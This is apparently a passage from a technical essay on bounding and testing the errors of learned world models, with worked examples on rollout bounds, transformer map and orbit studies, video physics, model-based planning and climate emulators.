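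*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained deliberately diverse models to answer questions about images. Three of them gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the images. The method combines selected features from several models into a single model that handles a wider range of shifts in the data. Someone still has to decide which features are right, and the ordinary test isn't enough to identify them.

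A search for disagreement can also produce an error bound. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed looking for a rival that agrees with the deployed model on ordinary data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. The correct answers are themselves one possible rival. If they disagree with the model no more sharply than the rival the search has found, then, apart from a correction for finite samples,

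$$\text{new error}\le\text{ordinary error}+\left(\text{disagreement on new data}-\text{disagreement on ordinary data}\right).$$

If the model's error on ordinary inputs is 3%, and the rival differs from the model on 1% of those inputs and 13% of new ones, the model's error on the new inputs is at most 15%. Calculating this bound requires no labels for the new data. However, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poor search for the rival makes the bound smaller and can make it invalid. If the search missed a rival that differs on 30% of the new inputs, the true error could be well above 15% even though the calculated bound is still 15%.

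## Learned world models and errors that grow over repeated prediction

World models predict an environment's next state from its present state and an action, such as a robot's motor command. When engineers train one on observations alone, they have no governing equation, so they can't bound a residual or look up a stability constant. They also have no parent simulation to run for cases the data don't cover. Observations can leave out part of the state. A single photograph of a moving ball doesn't show its speed, so even a perfect model couldn't predict the next photograph from it.

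Engineers can measure a world model's error on a single step by comparing its predictions with recorded next states. But they mostly use world models for rollouts, in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so an error at one step affects all the later ones.

### The rollout bound

Let $F$ be the true rule that takes one state to the next and $G$ the learned one, with the same actions for both. The true states are $x_0, x_1, \dots$ and the predicted ones are $y_0, y_1, \dots$, starting from the same point. By the triangle inequality,

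$$|y_{t+1}-x_{t+1}|\le|G(y_t)-G(x_t)|+|G(x_t)-F(x_t)|.$$

If $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the first term is at most $L$ times the error so far. The second is the one-step error at a true state. Suppose it never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The error after $n$ steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

This is the discrete-time counterpart of the Gronwall bound. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 11.6 for $L=1.1$ and about 0.1 for $L=0.9$. For $L=1$, the one-step errors add up to 0.5.

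The constant $L$ is a property of the network, so an engineer can bound it without knowing how the environment works. Bounding $\varepsilon$ is harder, because the bound has to hold at every true state on the trajectory and a test set gives only an average error. With $L=1.1$, a single error of 0.5 in one rare state could grow to about 23 over the next forty steps.

The bound is also often far too large. Suppose each step halves an object's velocity $v$ and moves its position from $x$ to $0.5x+v$. The Lipschitz constant is about 1.21, because an error in velocity also shifts the position. For a model with these dynamics and a one-step error of at most 0.01, the bound for 50 steps is about 590. But velocity errors halve at every step, and the model is never off by more than about 0.053. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that every step amplifies the error by the largest factor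 possible at any step and in any direction.

It also assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If $L=1$ and the one-step errors have random, independent signs, 50 errors of 0.01 typically add up to 0.07 instead of 0.5.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal range of variation. The useful forecast therefore lengthens only slowly as the model becomes more accurate. With $L=1.1$ and a tolerance of 1, a one-step error of 0.01 allows 25 steps, and an error of 0.001 allows 48.

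Even knowing the equation doesn't help much in bounding the error. In the stability estimate of Hsiang and colleagues for the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the factor multiplying an initial error is at least 12 for each model step of 0.1 time units. After eight steps the factor is about 485 million, and after the full 25 steps it is above $10^{27}$.

Their guaranteed limits on the residual, by contrast, stayed tight at all 25 steps. The upper and lower limits were within 4% of each other for the largest residual and within 15% for the root-mean-square residual. The residual was below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11, when the predicted field developed sharp features. Because the equation contains a fourth derivative, such features produce very large residuals even while the field's overall size looks moderate. The lower limit proves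 that the rollout no longer satisfies the equation, a failure that an engineer who watched only the field's size could miss.

If a learned model has no governing equation, certification can cover only the network's output. Hsiang and colleagues proved that, in one six-hour forecast, a pretrained weather model with 572.5 million parameters predicts no temperature above 47.24 °C in California. The highest value they sampled was 47.19 °C, so the bound is tight, but it applies only to the forecast, not to the actual temperature.

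The exact path of a chaotic system soon becomes unpredictable, so researchers compare long-run statistics, such as averages, the size of fluctuations, the frequency of extremes and how much of the variation occurs at each wavelength. These statistics can't replace short-range tests, because replaying recorded days in random order would reproduce every average and every daily extreme without forecasting anything.

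### Legal turns without a reliable map

A model can have a small one-step error without having learned the rules of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true rules are a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with altered distances, and a third on random walks.

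In all three cases, nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, but a program can score this high on such a test without tracking the state of the world. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore added a harder test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three transformers scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, and the one trained on random walks scored highest. The map they reconstructed from that model's routes still contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

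The researchers tested the practical consequences by adding detours. At each turn, they had a set chance of replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Without detours, the shortest-route model completed 99% of its routes validly. That fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour per turn and 6% with a 10% chance. Its training sequences averaged about 41 entries, and at a 1% chance per turn, roughly two thirds of routes that long would have no detour. The model may therefore have failed on almost every route that did have one. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes validly at a 75% chance.

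Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a more favourable conclusion. They could read the current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the signal for an intersection and gave the model a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most on 76.6% of the streets tested. They argue that the model's map is largely right but that the model sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of states in the test used to reconstruct the map. Strengthening the position signal restored much of the lost accuracy.

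They also checked 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test. The model had located both taxis correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, so the failures came from the long and unusual rides that followed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses a similar concern by using only test trips that don't require planning further ahead than the training trips did.

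This is good evidence about one model, but that model was the most robust of the three, and the analysis doesn't explain why the shortest-route model was so fragile. For anyone relying on a rollout, a model that loses its position is as harmful as one with a wrong map. The two faults may need different repairs, though, since a model that loses its position may only need longer training rides or an occasional correction to its position.

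### Orbits without Newton's law

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions of planets in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, which means a root-mean-square error below 1% of the spread in positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given data, to find the force law its predictions followed.

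Five samples of solar systems produced five different force laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass, so it didn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the design of the transformer. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin an unrelated random code. The network therefore had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. This made rollouts less stable, so they added noise to the training inputs to teach the network to predict from slightly wrong states.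 With the noise, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

The length of the history also mattered. A network that saw many past positions fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. One restricted to the most recent positions developed an internal representation of the force. The recent positions are enough because, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

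$$r_{t+1}\approx2r_t-r_{t-1}+a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the position and $a$ the acceleration due to gravity. Both methods work for an undisturbed orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through, however, the older positions belong to a different ellipse, and a model that fits one curve to all of them will go wrong.

The reply shows that a transformer can learn force-based dynamics, but under easier conditions. Each system had one planet, and the sun's pull was the same in all of them. Liu and colleagues also chose their changes knowing which law they wanted the network to find, which an engineer studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know.

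### Video models and the laws of motion

Video generators are candidates for general-purpose world models because they can learn from ordinary recordings. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls that roll, collide or fall. The models saw three frames and predicted the rest, and the team measured the balls' velocities in the predicted frames.

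For a ball moving at constant speed, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, only slightly above the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true videos. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside that range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

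The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn around midway. The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that pretrained video models reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle, so the closer fit was a poor guide to which model to trust. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds that the internal states of video models contain a readable signal of whether a motion is physically plausible, even when the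 generated video breaks the relevant law. This signal might serve as a warning, but it is not an error estimate.

In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally did worse when several laws applied in succession, because each event starts from the position and velocity left by the previous one. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a model that also takes actions as input, which was accurate in familiar conditions but consistently worse in unfamiliar ones, especially with deforming materials, particles and controls with many degrees of freedom.

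### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

In model-based reinforcement learning, a planner simulates many action sequences in a world model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. This favours sequences whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose the best plan earns a real reward of 10. The model predicts the reward correctly for 999 plans in 1,000, but for the remaining one it predicts 20 when the real reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.02. A planner that uses the model to score 10,000 random plans will almost certainly come across some of the bad ones, choose one and earn nothing. The average test error is misleading here because it weights plans by how often they occur in the test set, while the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward.

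Ensembles are the usual defence. PETS, published by Kurtland Chua and colleagues in 2018, trains several networks on resampled data and scores each plan by its average reward over simulations with different networks. If only one of five networks makes the mistake in the example and the others correctly predict 0, the bad plan averages 4 and the planner chooses the plan that is actually best. PETS also carries out only the first action of a plan before it observes the real state and plans again, so errors have less time to grow.

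MOPO, which Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, is for cases where the program has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

If $\lambda u$ is large enough to cover the effect of the model's error at every state and action, a plan's penalized reward is a lower bound on its true reward. The error is unknown, so in practice $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. The networks learn these standard deviations from the recordings, and nothing guarantees that they are large enough for states and actions outside them.

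Like the seed spread, both methods miss errors that all the networks share. The problem is worse in planning than in ordinary prediction, because a planner that avoids disagreement searches for plans with high predicted reward on which the networks agree, including plans whose outcomes they all mispredict in the same way. The most direct check is to carry out some of the chosen plans and compare the real rewards with the predicted ones, but this isn't possible before deployment when the only data are fixed recordings.

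### Conservation checks

Even without the full equations, engineers often know that some quantity, such as mass or energy, must stay constant. A violation proves that the prediction is wrong and gives a lower limit on the error. If a closed tank holds 100 kilograms of water and the rollout ends with 98, the predicted amounts in the tank's parts must be wrong by at least 2 kilograms in total.

Passing the check proves much less, because a model can conserve energy and angular momentum and still predict the wrong position. Suppose a model keeps a planet on the correct circular orbit and predicts the correct speed, but moves the planet 1% too little at each step. Its energy and angular momentum are exactly right, yet after 50 orbits the predicted planet is on the opposite side of the sun from the real one. A network that enforces conservation by design will pass the check whatever its other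 errors.

### Long runs of weather and climate emulators

A weather emulator that works well for ten days may drift or produce absurd values after a few months. Developers of climate emulators therefore run them for simulated years or decades and check that the results stay realistic. In 2023, Oliver Watt-Meyer and colleagues reported that their emulator ACE remained stable for 100 simulated years and nearly conserved moisture without an explicit constraint to do so.

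A model can also be too stable. In the same year, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested the weather emulator Pangu-Weather by making very small changes to the starting state. Such changes grow quickly at first in the real atmosphere and in conventional models, but they didn't in the emulator. Someone relying on the emulator would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. With starting errors as large as those of current forecasts, the emulator behaved much like a conventional model.

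Stability also doesn't show that an emulator will respond correctly to new conditions. Suppose the true rule keeps 95% of a region's departure from normal temperature at each step, while the emulator keeps 90%. If departures in the training data never exceed 0.1 degrees, the one-step error is at most 0.005 degrees. Under an added steady warming of 0.1 degrees per step, the true temperature settles at $0.1/(1-0.95)=2$ degrees above normal and the emulator's at 1 degree. Both runs are stable, and without the added warming both have the correct average. Comparing the size of the natural fluctuations would reveal the fault, because the emulator's would be about 28% too small.

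Developers who train an emulator on a climate simulation can check its response to warming directly by running the simulation under warmer conditions. If they train a model only on past observations, they have no records of a much warmer climate to test it against.
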